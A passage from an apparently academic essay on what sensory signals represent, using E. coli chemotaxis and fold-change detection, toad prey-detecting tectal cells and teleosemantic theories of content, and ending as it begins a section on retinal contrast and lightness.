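*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the guts of people and other animals, responds to change and adapts to steady levels, as the skin's temperature receptors do. Biologists know nearly every protein on the route from a chemical outside the cell to the motors that move it, whereas nobody yet knows the whole route from the temperature receptors to behaviour. This makes *E. coli* a good case for asking what a signal of change is about.

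### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating four to six long filaments called flagella. When they rotate counterclockwise, the cell moves forward in a fairly straight line, called a *run*. When they rotate clockwise, the cell *tumbles* and ends up facing in a new, random direction. The cell can't steer towards anything, but it becomes less likely to tumble if the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, rises during a run. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations, a process called *chemotaxis*.

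The cell senses changes in concentration over time as it swims, as Sontag (2025) explains in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*. It does not compare the concentrations at its front and back.

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how far back the comparison reaches. They held cells still, changed the concentration of an attractant by 10%, and recorded the activity of a signalling enzyme in 442 cells. The activity changed within a fraction of a second, then returned to baseline with a time constant of about 10 seconds. Their fitted curve implies that the cell compares concentrations from roughly the last 0.85 seconds with those from the several seconds before. The two periods have equal and opposite total weight, so a steady concentration has no effect, however high it is.

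### The memory in the receptors

*Fold-change detection in a whole-pathway model of Escherichia coli chemotaxis* (Edgington and Tindall, 2014) describes the proteins involved. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme, CheA. Active CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then diffuses to the motors and makes a tumble more likely. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, the amount of phosphorylated CheY falls, and the cell keeps running.

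Two more enzymes produce adaptation. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. CheB needs phosphate from CheA to do this, so when attractant lowers CheA's activity, CheB removes methyl groups more slowly while CheR keeps adding them. The methyl groups build up until CheA is as active as it was before. *Universal Response-Adaptation Relation in Bacterial Chemotaxis* describes this methylation as the short-term memory needed for a comparison over time.

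Lecture notes on the subject, the Weizmann Institute's *Fold-change detection*, reduce the system to two equations:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (S/K)^n} \qquad\qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = c\,K\,(a_{st} - a)$$

Here $S$ is the concentration of attractant and $a$ is the activity of CheA. $K$ is the concentration at which activity would fall to half its maximum. It rises as the receptors gain methyl groups, so it serves as the memory. The baseline activity is $a_{st}$. The parameter $n$ sets how steeply activity falls as attractant rises, and $c$ sets the speed of adaptation.

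$K$ rises when activity is below the baseline, which brings activity back up, and falls when activity is above it. $K$ stops changing only when activity is exactly at the baseline, and $K$ is then proportional to the concentration outside.

### Two doublings

Suppose the baseline activity is 0.5 and $n$ is 2. One cell has adapted to 10 micromolar of attractant and another to 100 micromolar, so $K$ is 10 in the first and 100 in the second. If both concentrations double, to 20 and 200, $S/K$ jumps to 2 in both cells and the activity drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. $K$ then climbs to 20 in the first cell and 200 in the second. Since $K$ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, both cells take the same time to recover, and no one could tell them apart from the activity of CheA alone.

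If the cell at 100 micromolar had received the same 10 micromolar increase as the other cell, its activity would have fallen only to about 0.45.

Biologists call this property *fold-change detection*. The whole response, including its size, shape and duration, depends only on the ratio of the new concentration to the old one. Sontag stresses that this property is stronger than adaptation. If we remove the factor $K$ from the right-hand side of the second equation, both cells still adapt perfectly, but the cell at 100 micromolar takes ten times as long. In a survey of half a million simple circuits described in the Weizmann Institute notes, about 10% adapted exactly but only 0.1% had fold-change detection. Adaptation alone doesn't give a cell fold-change detection, which is some reason to think that fold-change detection is useful in its own right.

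In a system that adapts like this, the output to the motors cannot carry any information about the background level. *Nonadaptive Fluctuation in an Adaptive Sensory System* says this of the whole system, but the cell's receptors do carry such information. In Edgington and Tindall's model, each doubling of the background adds the same amount to the receptors' methylation level, so the methylation level reflects the concentration. But methylation affects the motors only through CheA, where the effect of the concentration cancels it out, and nothing in the model uses it as information about the background level.

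### Response rescaling in real cells

A 1973 experiment described in the Weizmann Institute notes had already suggested that *E. coli* responds to proportional changes in concentration. Mesibov, Ordal and Adler let bacteria adapt to a background of attractant, then put in a pipette containing 3.2 times that concentration. About the same number of bacteria swam into the pipette within an hour whether the background was low or up to a thousand times higher.

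Lazova, Ahmed and colleagues (2011), in *Response rescaling in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the signalling pathway directly. They fixed cells in place and tracked the pathway's output with a fluorescence method that shows when two proteins in a living cell are close together. They then exposed the cells to α-methylaspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate, at a concentration that rose and fell around a background level. When they multiplied the entire pattern by a constant, including the background, the response kept the same shape and size. This held from about 20 micromolar to 3 millimolar. They also found that free-swimming cells responded to gradients in the same way whatever the overall concentration, and that the time cells took to adapt stayed the same over a roughly 10,000-fold range of backgrounds.

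Fold-change detection has limits. The doubling from 10 to 20 micromolar in the example above lies just below its range for α-methylaspartate, so a real cell would probably respond less to it than to a doubling from 100 to 200. In other experiments, described in *Predicting chemical environments of bacteria from receptor signaling*, Clausznitzer, Micali and colleagues (2014) found that adaptation times were similar at different background concentrations after small proportional changes, but not after large ones. Fold-change detection also can't apply to a step up from zero, because there is no ratio to detect.

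### A hundredth of a bit per second

How much does a cell find out about where it is going? In a gradient that does not change over time, the proportional change in concentration that a swimming cell meets is

$$\frac{d \ln c}{dt} = g\,v_x$$

where $c$ is the concentration at the cell, $g$ is the proportional steepness of the gradient and $v_x$ is the cell's speed up it. In the 2021 study, Mattingly and colleagues combined the response they had measured in fixed cells with the random fluctuations in those cells and the tracks of swimming ones. They estimated that in gradients about a centimetre to a few millimetres long, the cell gains something like 0.01 bits per second about this quantity.

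That is very little, since a cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second, to determine before each tumble whether it was going up or down the gradient. If up and down are equally likely, a yes-or-no signal that is right only 56% of the time carries about a hundredth of a bit.

Yet the cells climbed at about 66% of the highest speed that the theory allows for the information they had. In the steepest gradient in the study, this was about 1.7 micrometres per second, for a cell that swims at roughly 20. A poor signal is enough because the cell acts on it again and again, and a mistaken run wastes only about a second. The signal is very far from the constant correlation that Akins's traditional view requires, but it still guides the cell to its destination.

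E. coli uses only a small share of the information that reaches it about a gradient. Attractant molecules reach a cell at random, so even a perfect counter would be unsure whether the concentration was changing. Berg and Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria come close to this physical limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated the limit and compared it with recordings from single cells. At 1 micromolar of aspartate, about 120,000 molecules reach the cell's sensor each second. In very shallow gradients, the cell's signalling captured at most about 1.4% of the information available in their arrivals. The share rose to about 10% in steeper gradients, where even a poor sensor can do fairly well. Most of the loss came from slow fluctuations inside the cell.

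A 2019 study had put another bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about six of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues object that this study assumed the cell starts afresh every tenth of a second, but a real cell can average over a longer time. With that correction, *Vibrio* is about 90 times further from the limit.

So the cell, rather than physics, limits the accuracy of *E. coli*'s sensing. The reason is less clear. More accurate sensing may require too much energy, or the sensor may have to compromise because it covers a wide range of concentrations and several chemicals. Either explanation would fit Akins's account of what senses are for.

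### What is the signal about?

If the signal is the amount of phosphorylated CheY, which falls when conditions are improving, it could be about the receptors, the change in concentration over time, the gradient in space, or something like "better this way".

The bacterium's signal could be about a recent change in how many of its receptors have attractant bound to them, which is the proximal counterpart of a change in the concentration around the cell. It can't be about the number of bound receptors itself, because a cell adapted to 1 millimolar has more of them than a cell adapted to 100 micromolar, and the signal is the same in both.

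The signal most closely follows change over time. But in nature a rise over time matters to the cell because it usually means that there is more attractant ahead. Lazova and colleagues separated the two by fixing a cell in place and raising the concentration around it. The signal fell as it would have during a run up a gradient. It was accurate if it is about change over time, but false if it is about a gradient that the cell is climbing, because the cell was not moving.

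The gradient is an objective property. It exists whether or not a bacterium is swimming in it, and a chemist could map it. A signal of concentration level would reveal the gradient less directly, because the same 100 micromolar could occur close to a weak source or far from a strong one, and the cell couldn't get a direction from one reading in either case. It would have to store the reading and compare it with the next, as it already does through methylation.

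Ignoring the concentration level also removes the effect of the source's strength. According to the Weizmann Institute notes, the concentration at each point around a source is proportional to the source's strength, so a source ten times as strong makes the concentration ten times as high everywhere and leaves the proportional steepness $g$ unchanged. This omission makes the signal a better guide to something outside the organism, though Akins is right that senses like this one omit a great deal. A cell swimming up an exponential gradient meets the same proportional change every second, so its signal neither fades nor saturates. On this basis, Clausznitzer and colleagues suggest that such gradients may be typical of the places where *E. coli* lives.

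This is a modest constancy, since the response to a gradient stays the same while the concentration at the receptors varies more than a hundredfold. The constancy extends no further, because a fast cell in a shallow gradient can have the same signal as a slow cell in a steep one, and a moving cell can have the same signal as a stationary one. Burge would call all of this registering a stimulus rather than perceiving.

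Reading the signal as "better this way" comes closest to Akins's idea of a narcissistic sense. One point in favour of this reading is that the signal isn't specific to one chemical, since the same receptor binds both aspartate and the sugar maltose. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Hart, Mayo and colleagues (2013) predict from a model that the cell multiplies the proportional changes in the two chemicals if the receptor has equal numbers of binding sites for each. If aspartate doubled while maltose halved, the cell would then not respond. If the signal were about aspartate, it would have missed the doubling, but it might be accurate if it were about whether things were improving overall.

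But reading the signal as "better" also makes it false more often. *E. coli* climbs gradients of α-methylaspartate, the attractant in many of these experiments, even though the cells cannot digest it. On this reading, the signal correctly indicates where the attractant is but misrepresents it as worth having, much as menthol makes skin feel cold when it is not cooling.

### Senders and receivers

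One way to choose between these contents is to ask what the signal does for its receiver. For this purpose, philosophers have used a model from game theory in which a *sender* responds to some condition by producing a signal, and a *receiver* responds to the signal with an act that is beneficial only if it suits the condition. When a bird gives an alarm call and the rest of the flock looks up, the caller is the sender and the others are the receivers. In *The Senses as Signalling Systems*, Ganson (2018) uses the model to explain what it takes for an organism to have a sense and what makes a sensory state accurate. Ganson sees it as an advantage that the approach explains why biologists attribute senses to plants, fungi and algae.

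In *E. coli*, the receptors and CheA are the sender, phosphorylated CheY is the signal and the flagellar motor is the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines a signal's informational content as which conditions it makes more or less probable, and by how much. Suppose again that the signal is right 56% of the time. When it favours running, the probability that the cell is heading up the gradient rises from 50% to 56%, and the probability that it is heading down falls from 50% to 44%.

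Content of this kind includes everything that correlates with the signal, including the state of the receptors, so it can't be used to decide between the candidates. Like any correlation, it also cannot be false. The motor, which receives the signal, responds by keeping the cell running. This helps the cell when there is more attractant further along the same path, but not merely because more receptors have become occupied, as the fixed cells show. The receiver's response is therefore a reason to think the signal is about the gradient, relative to the direction in which the cell is swimming.

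If selected function sets the standard for error, as in teleosemantics, a cell that keeps running down the gradient because of a random fluctuation in CheA has a false signal. Based on the figures above, this would happen nearly half the time.

The model does not settle whether the content is "more attractant ahead" or "better this way", because that depends on whether success means reaching the attractant or benefiting from it. A cell can reach α-methylaspartate, for example, without benefiting from it.

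### Is representation now too cheap?

Many philosophers would say that a theory of representation is mistaken if it counts a bacterium's motor protein as a representation. The chemistry already explains each run without any reference to accuracy. When attractant binds, CheA slows down, CheY loses its phosphate and the motor keeps turning counterclockwise.

The philosopher William Ramsey makes the point with a gun's firing pin. The pin's movement carries information that someone has pulled the trigger, but the information plays no part in firing the bullet. Dretske had a related worry about hard-wired behaviour. If the correlation between a signal and the world disappeared, a hard-wired response would carry on as before, so the correlation cannot explain it.

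A common remedy is to require that a representation be able to function independently of any one stimulus. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026), Ward applies a similar requirement to states that direct an action instead of describing a situation. Such a state counts as a representation only if its contribution can be separated from any particular behaviour. Ward concludes that we should attribute content to these states much more sparingly. Phosphorylated CheY would probably not qualify, because its main effect is to reverse the motors.

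Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, replies that information explains why a behaviour succeeds, even if it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurs. One can test this by changing the information and leaving the mechanism alone. Some molluscs close their shells when a shadow falls on them. If they spread to a place without predators, shadows will still trigger the reflex through the same cells, but the reflex will no longer protect them, because a shadow will no longer raise the probability that a predator is near.

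The same test works for *E. coli*. If the concentration of attractant in a chamber rose and fell over time but was the same everywhere at any moment, the cell's chemistry would be unchanged and its runs would still get longer whenever the concentration rose, but they wouldn't take it anywhere better. To explain why the same behaviour brings cells to food in a real gradient, we have to mention the correlation between the signal and what lies ahead of the cell. The firing pin is different because its only job is to set off the cartridge, and its movement doesn't have to match any further condition.

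This test excludes a polar bear's white coat, even though the coat would also become useless in a place without snow. The coat is not a signal, because it stays white whatever the conditions and no receiver acts on it.

I find Ganson's reply convincing about information.

The example shows that a correlation with the world can explain success, but Ganson sets aside the problem of error in that paper. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga goes further and argues that many simple detectors are genuine representations. On Artiga's view, attributing content to them helps explain behaviour, guides research and allows for misrepresentation.

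The work on *E. coli* partly supports the claim about research. To calculate how many bits per second a cell gains, researchers must first decide what the bits are about. Mattingly and colleagues chose the proportional change in concentration rather than the level, because the speed at which a cell climbs the gradient depends on that change. But their calculations needed only signal and noise, not the idea of a false signal. That idea is useful mainly for describing single runs. If a cell swims the wrong way for a second, the chemistry explains why it kept going, and calling the signal false adds that the signal favoured running while the concentration was falling.

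## Frogs and toads that see only moving prey

*E. coli* swims towards a chemical it cannot digest, and frogs and toads make a similar mistake with their eyes. A frog will snap at a scrap of meat on a string, or almost any other small object that moves like an insect, but it will starve among flies that keep still. Philosophers who think that biological function determines a signal's content have argued about the frog's snap for decades, often without looking closely at the biology. The biology matters because the main theories disagree about whether a snap at the wrong thing begins with a false signal.

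### Four kinds of fibre in the frog's optic nerve

Physiologists had earlier studied the frog's eye with small spots of light and found nerve fibres that fired when a spot appeared, when it disappeared, or both. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, thought spots might be the wrong thing to show an animal that hunts insects. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of leopard frogs while moving objects over the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye. Each object had a small magnet attached, so the experimenters could move it with a larger magnet from outside.

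Nearly all the fibres belonged to one of four groups. Each fibre had a receptive field, a patch of the visual scene where events affected its firing. The sizes below are in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about 2°.

| Fibre | Receptive field | What makes it fire | If the object stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | About 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than its background | It keeps firing |
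| Convexity | Somewhat larger | A small dark object, or a dark corner | It keeps firing until a moment of darkness |
| Moving edge | About 12° | Any edge that moves | It stops firing |
| Dimming | About 15° | A fall in light, or a dark object moving in | It fires for a long time if the object is large |

The convexity fibres, which became the famous ones, respond best to a dark object no more than 3° across and hardly at all to an object lighter than its background. When the experimenters moved a dark 8° square through a 7° field, the fibre did not respond if an edge came first but responded well if a corner did. They also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not respond when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The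 fibre therefore needs a small object to move differently from its background.

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". If a small dark object moves into a fibre's field and stops, the fibre keeps firing for a long time, even though the frog ignores a still bug. A tenth of a second of darkness ends the response, which does not return with the light, although the object is still there. The contrast fibres do start firing again when the light returns. Signals about motionless flies can therefore reach the frog's brain, so the frog apparently starves because it doesn't use them to feed.

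All four groups of fibres respond much the same when the light is 300 times dimmer. A few other fibres fire faster the darker it is over a wide area, so the frog's optic nerve does include some absolute coding. Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the eye does not send the brain a copy of the light reaching it. The traditional view Akins describes requires something close to such a copy, so there was already good evidence against it 37 years before Akins's paper.

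### Worms and antiworms

Later researchers looked for a bug detector in the brain instead of the eye. According to Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, measurements by Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls showed that no single class of fibre from the eye detects flies or beetles. Ewert's group at the University of Kassel worked with common toads. A toad that sees prey first turns to face it. If the prey circles the toad at a steady speed, the toad turns repeatedly, so the number of turns per minute measures how readily the toad treats an object as prey.

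Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, analysed results from 20 toads. The smallest object was a black square 2.5 mm across, which moved against a white background 7 cm from the eye. The others were stripes of the same width and up to ten times as long. A stripe moving along its long axis was called a "worm", and the same stripe moving at right angles to that axis was called an "antiworm". The toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it.

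To put a number on the preference, the researchers used

$$D = \frac{R_W - R_A}{R_W + R_A}$$

where $R_W$ and $R_A$ are the responses to a worm and to an antiworm of the same size. If a toad turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, for example, $D$ would be 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that it turned only towards the worm.

Whether a stripe counts as a worm to a toad depends on how its shape relates to its movement. A horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down. Tadpoles, which are vegetarian, don't prefer worms to antiworms, but toads do after metamorphosis, even without any experience of catching prey. The preference is therefore probably a product of natural selection and not of learning.

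The researchers then compared the toads' turning with the firing of 89 nerve cells in paralysed toads. The cells were in the retina, the optic tectum (the main visual area of the toad's midbrain) and the nearby pretectal thalamus. For worms of different lengths, the firing of every class of cell correlated at 0.9 with the toads' turning. For antiworms, the correlation was still 0.9 for one class in the tectum, called T5(2), but 0.5 for a neighbouring class, T5(1), and 0.2 for the pretectal cells.

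This evidence is weak on its own. Each curve is based on only five lengths, and one class of retinal cell reached 0.8 for antiworms. Ewert and colleagues also stress that the T5(2) cells are not specific to worms. They respond to squares too, though less strongly. The case for the importance of T5(2) cells depends much more on recordings from moving toads and on the effects of stimulating or damaging the brain.

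### Stimulating and damaging the toad's brain

Ewert reports that in freely moving toads, a T5(2) cell fired rapidly just before the toad turned towards a worm. Another cell fired rapidly before a snap and fell silent during it. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When a toad was inattentive, the cell fired only weakly even for a worm, but still more than for an antiworm.

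Electrically stimulating the tectum near these cells made toads turn or snap as if prey were at the corresponding place in the visual field. Stimulating the pretectal thalamus made them avoid or flee from something that wasn't there.

After damage to the pretectal thalamus, the T5(2) cells fired strongly at antiworms as well as worms, and the toads treated every moving object as prey and no longer tried to escape from any of them. Ewert infers that T5(2) cells normally combine excitation from T5(1) cells, which are sensitive to length along the direction of movement, with inhibition from pretectal cells, which are sensitive to length across it. On this account, the damage removes the inhibition, so neither the cells nor the toad can distinguish worms from antiworms.

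Ewert's group also found a form of size constancy. An object covers a smaller visual angle when it is further away, and retinal cells respond to that angle. But in freely moving toads, cells in the tectum responded to the object's real size, within limits. Toads can do this with one eye, using distance cues such as the focusing of the lens and the shift of the image as they move. In paralysed toads, the tectal cells responded to visual angle as well, perhaps because the animals lacked these cues. So when the toad can move, its tectum does some of the decoding that Akins said nobody should take for granted.

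### One snap at a pellet

Suppose a dark pellet rolls past a toad. The toad's T5(2) cells fire, and it turns, snaps and swallows the pellet. Something has gone wrong, but it is less clear whether the cells gave a false signal or the toad misused an accurate one.

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all hold teleosemantic theories, which take the standard of error from biological function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a part can have a function it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does.

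According to Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another, in his sense, if it makes the other certain, given the right background conditions. A state gets its function when selection or learning recruits it to cause a movement because of what it indicates. T5(2) firing misrepresents the pellet if its function is to indicate food, but it is accurate if its function is to indicate something small, dark and moving.

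Dretske discussed the same difficulty in sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In nature, the magnets guide the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment they need, but an experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's states have a determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. On that view, the inborn response to prey of a toad that has just metamorphosed would have no determinate content. An older toad might qualify, since toads can learn. Ewert reports that hand-fed toads become less selective about what they treat as prey. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content at all, so his rule does not settle the case of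 the pellet.

Under Millikan's rule, a state's content is the condition that has to hold for the systems that use the state to perform their functions in the normal way. In the toad, those systems turn the body, flick out the tongue and swallow. Their work helped the toad's ancestors only when there was food where the ancestors snapped. So T5(2) firing means, roughly, that there is food in that place, and it is a misrepresentation when the toad snaps at the pellet. The firing has this content even though nothing in the toad's eye or brain can detect nutritional value. The signal can also be false often, provided that it was true often enough to explain why the snapping system survived.

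Neander's rule starts from the system that produces the state. If a sensory system has the function of responding to something by producing a certain state, the state represents that thing. According to Neander, the toad's visual system has the function of responding to things that are small, dark and moving. The pellet is all three, so the signal is accurate and the mistake is in how the toad uses it. Under a further clause, the state represents the most distant cause that fits the rule, which excludes causes nearer the eye, such as the light the pellet reflects.

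On Neander's theory, a toad can still be wrong about a white worm even though it is right about a black pellet. Toads snap at the front end of a black worm on a white background, which is a sensible way to catch a real one. If the worm is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. According to Ewert, this is because the cells respond to a drop in brightness, which occurs at the back of the white worm as the black background reappears behind it. If T5(2) firing represents something dark and moving at that place, the representation is false, because the only thing moving there is white.

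### Why selection does not settle the content

The disagreement over the pellet is an example of the *indeterminacy problem*. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián explain that a theory has this problem when it leaves too many candidates for what a state represents. For example, activity in the eye's light receptors makes it more probable that light is striking the retina, but also that it is sunny and that the shops are open.

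Adding function to correlation excludes the shops, but it doesn't settle whether the signal is about food or small dark things. The toad's ancestors ate well because they snapped at small, dark, moving things and because enough of those things were food. Selection depended on both facts. It would not have favoured the response if such things had never been food, or if food had been large, pale and still.

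Counting how often the signal occurs with each thing it might represent doesn't help. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a predator that avoids anything resembling a bee, in a place where 40% of the insects that fit this description are bees and 60% are droneflies, which are harmless. The predator's signal occurs more often with droneflies, but if it represented droneflies, it would be a mystery why the predator avoided them. Artiga and Sebastián think it represents bees, or something like dangerous animals. They allow that, for a simple predator, it might seem plausible that the signal represents only "something that looks like a bee", which is close to Neander's answer for the toad.

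The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin draw a more radical conclusion, which Mann and Pain describe and reject in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021). Hutto and Myin accept that selection can give an animal states that guide its responses to things in the world. But they think a state with content must represent its object under some description, and that facts about selection can't supply the description. On their view, the toad's state would guide its snap without having any content. This resembles the reading of Akins on which the senses represent nothing.

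Mann and Pain answer that a state needs conditions under which it is true or false, but needn't represent its object under a particular description. Millikan's theory supplies those conditions. Their reply works well for a fly, which is both food and a small dark moving thing, so the signal is true on either reading. The pellet is harder, because the signal is true if it means "small dark moving thing" and false if it means "food". Anyone who wants to say whether the toad is mistaken must still choose between the two readings or explain why both are right.

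### Neander's appeal to neuroscience

Neander chooses between possible contents by asking which one helps scientists explain how a toad recognises prey. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, identify two principles in her argument. The first is that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the second is that later stages of processing must be able to extract the content from the output of the retina.

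Nutritional value fails on both counts. A plastic copy of a mealworm that looked and moved exactly like the real one would make the toad's T5(2) cells fire in the same way. Turning the copy through ninety degrees while keeping its direction of movement the same would almost stop the firing, although the copy's nutritional value would not change. Ewert's explanation of the cells mentions the object's length along and across its direction of movement, as well as excitation and inhibition. No stage in the pathway adds information about whether the object is edible.

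The damaged toads also support Neander's view. None of Ewert's stripes was food. If T5(2) firing means food, a healthy toad is wrong about a worm stripe, and a damaged toad makes the same kind of error about both a worm stripe and an antiworm stripe. If the firing represents a worm-like shape in motion, the healthy toad is right about both stripes, and the damaged toad is wrong only about the antiworm stripe, which is where the damage changed its response.

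Millikan could reply that explaining how the toad detects prey is different from explaining what detection is for. A technician can explain why a smoke alarm failed to go off by describing its battery, but that doesn't mean the alarm was about batteries. The reply has some force, though the comparison favours Neander in one respect. Smoke is part of what sets off the alarm, just as the shape of a moving stripe is part of what sets off the toad's response, while the fire that the owner cares about may be in another room.

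Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, thinks that Neander has won the argument against other teleosemantic theories but that this does not help teleosemantics. To explain how the toad recognises prey, a scientist has to identify the T5(2) cells and specify what activates them. Neither task requires a claim about what the cells were selected for. Egan argues that computational theories in general have their own standard of error. If an adding device is given 57 and 43 and goes into the state that stands for 99, it has made a mistake whatever its history.

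Egan's point applies well to the experiments. Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey detectors", but defines prey by the toads' own behaviour, as the range of shapes they turn towards when those shapes move in a certain way. A cardboard stripe can therefore count as prey even though a motionless beetle can't. So the term doesn't support Millikan's view that the content is food, and the research would be the same if nobody had ever asked about function.

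Function is still useful. Without it, we can say that the damaged toad responds differently from a healthy one, but we need some further reason to call the healthy response correct. Egan would take that reason from the computation that explains the toad's success, and Neander would take it from what the system was selected to do. Both give the same answer in this case, so we can't use the toad to choose between them.

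Mendelovici and Bourget have a different worry. Even if neuroscientists need states with functions of carrying information, it doesn't follow that these functions are enough to produce aboutness in the ordinary sense, the kind involved in tasting coffee or remembering a beach. If they aren't enough, that would matter a good deal to the plan of *A mark of the mental* to start from the senses, even if the account of the toad is right.

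### Moths that hear bats

Ganson, whose defence of representations in simple reflexes came up in the discussion of *E. coli*, doubts that we have to choose between the stimulus and what it means for the animal. *The dual role of sensory systems* (Ganson 2026) starts with moths whose hearing protects them from bats. Bats hunt by echolocation, making high-pitched sounds and listening for the echoes, and a moth that hears the sounds takes evasive action.

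High-frequency sound has shaped the input side of the moth's system, the receptor, because a receptor that did not respond to it would be useless. The threat from bats has shaped the output side, the escape response, because only that threat makes fleeing worthwhile. Ganson calls a threat or a resource an *affordance*, meaning something in the surroundings that can harm or benefit the animal. The dispute is over whether the system's function is to indicate the sound or the bat.

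Ganson agrees that explanations in cognitive science, which Neander relies on, favour the sound over the bat. But sensory ecology studies what information organisms need and how they have evolved to get it. A moth needs information about bats, and needs information about sound only because that is how it can detect them. On this view, basic senses genuinely carry information about both stimuli and affordances.

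Looking at the receptor alone would not reveal the second role. In *Evolutionary escalation*, a review of the contest between bats and moths, ter Hofstede and Ratcliffe report that ears evolved in many different places on insects' bodies and that the original selection pressure differed between groups. Two insects might therefore respond to similar sounds for different reasons. To find out what the sound indicates, a biologist would have to study how each insect lives and what its response achieves.

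If we extend Ganson's view to the toad, the T5(2) firing when it snaps at the pellet accurately reports something small, dark and moving, but falsely reports food. One signal can do both. Dretske imagined a neighbourhood where people make doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them. A squirrel's ring accurately indicates that the button has been pressed, but is misleading about a visitor.

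Neander could object that the firing carries information about food without representing it, just as red spots carry information about measles. To answer this, Ganson needs the stronger claim that providing information about the affordance is part of the system's *job*. The moth's flight response gives some support to that claim, because it would have no point unless the signal was a sign of bats. The toad gives similar support, because Ewert's group traced the fibres of its prey-selective cells to the nerve cells that control the jaw and tongue muscles, which are there to catch food.

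But giving a signal two contents also makes the theory less demanding. If a theorist can always add the affordance to the stimulus, the same signal can be false about one and true about the other, and it becomes harder to say simply that the animal got something wrong. Ganson's view is most useful when the theorist says what each content explains. The stimulus explains why the toad snapped at the pellet and not at a still fly, while the food explains why toads snap at all.

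### Does survival make the content relative to the toad?

Evolution has made the toad's visual system sensitive to a few features that help the toad catch prey and avoid predators. Akins would call this selectivity narcissistic, but it is harder to say whether it makes the content of the toad's signals relative to the toad.

On Neander's account, selection explains why the toad's cells respond to one property and not another, but the property itself doesn't depend on toads. Similarly, a manufacturer makes an alarm sensitive to smoke because people care about fires, but the amount of smoke in a room doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. Anyone with a ruler could measure a stripe's length along and across its direction of movement. Tectal cells also respond to real size, within limits, which supports this account because a stripe 20 mm long stays 20 mm long wherever the toad sits.

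The other answer is that the toad's needs also affect the category's boundaries. Beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes have little in common except that they have a narrow outline as they crawl and that toads eat them. Ewert reports that the range of shapes a toad treats as prey changes with the time of day, the season, motivation and learning. In the mating season, toads are interested mainly in objects about the size of another toad, and they are harder to provoke into hunting. On Millikan's theory, the content itself refers to the animal's needs, since a toad's food differs from a horse's.

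The recordings from inattentive toads help to separate these two effects. The cells fired less in response to a worm when the toad was not ready to hunt, but they still responded more to worms than to antiworms. The toad's state seems to have changed how strongly it responded to a shape without removing the difference between the shapes. This fits the idea that the cells respond to an objective property, with a strength that depends on the toad's needs. But those needs affect more than the strength of the response, because learning can change which shapes count as prey, and the pretectal connections that exclude antiworms can be modified.

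Even if the toad's signal means food for toads, it is still about the world, just as calling a box too heavy for its lifter is still about the box. The pellet is not food for toads, however hungry the toad is or however eagerly it snaps. Facts about the pellet make the signal false if it means food, and true if it means something small, dark and moving. Tuning to survival can therefore make a signal's content relative to an organism, but that content still concerns things outside the organism.

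## Edges of light and the lightness of surfaces

Some cells in the toad's brain track an object's real size while its image in the eye grows and shrinks. Human vision does something similar with *lightness*, meaning how white, grey or black a surface looks. A sheet of paper looks white both under a bedside lamp and in the garden, where it may send a hundred times as much light to the eye. Most of the fibres that leave the eye signal contrast rather than the amount of light, so lightness is a good case for asking whether an animal can use contrast signals to detect a stable property of the things around it.

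### How the retina signals contrast

Sunlight at noon is more than a hundred million times as strong as starlight, but a fibre in the optic nerve rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. If its firing rate represented the amount of light on one fixed scale, a white page and a grey one in the same room would produce almost the same rate. Widening the pupil from 2 to 8 millimetres across lets in only 16 times as much light, which isn't enough to solve the problem.

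The light receptors do much more by adapting. Light closes channels through which calcium enters the receptor, and the fall in calcium weakens the receptor's response to further light. Over a wide range, the response to a small change then depends roughly on the size of the change as a proportion of the background. Let $L$ be the luminance of a small patch, meaning the intensity of the light it sends to the eye, and $L_b$ the luminance of its background. The contrast is

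$$C = \frac{L - L_b}{L_b}$$

When two areas lie side by side and neither is the background, researchers often divide by the sum instead:

$$C = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{L_1 + L_2}$$

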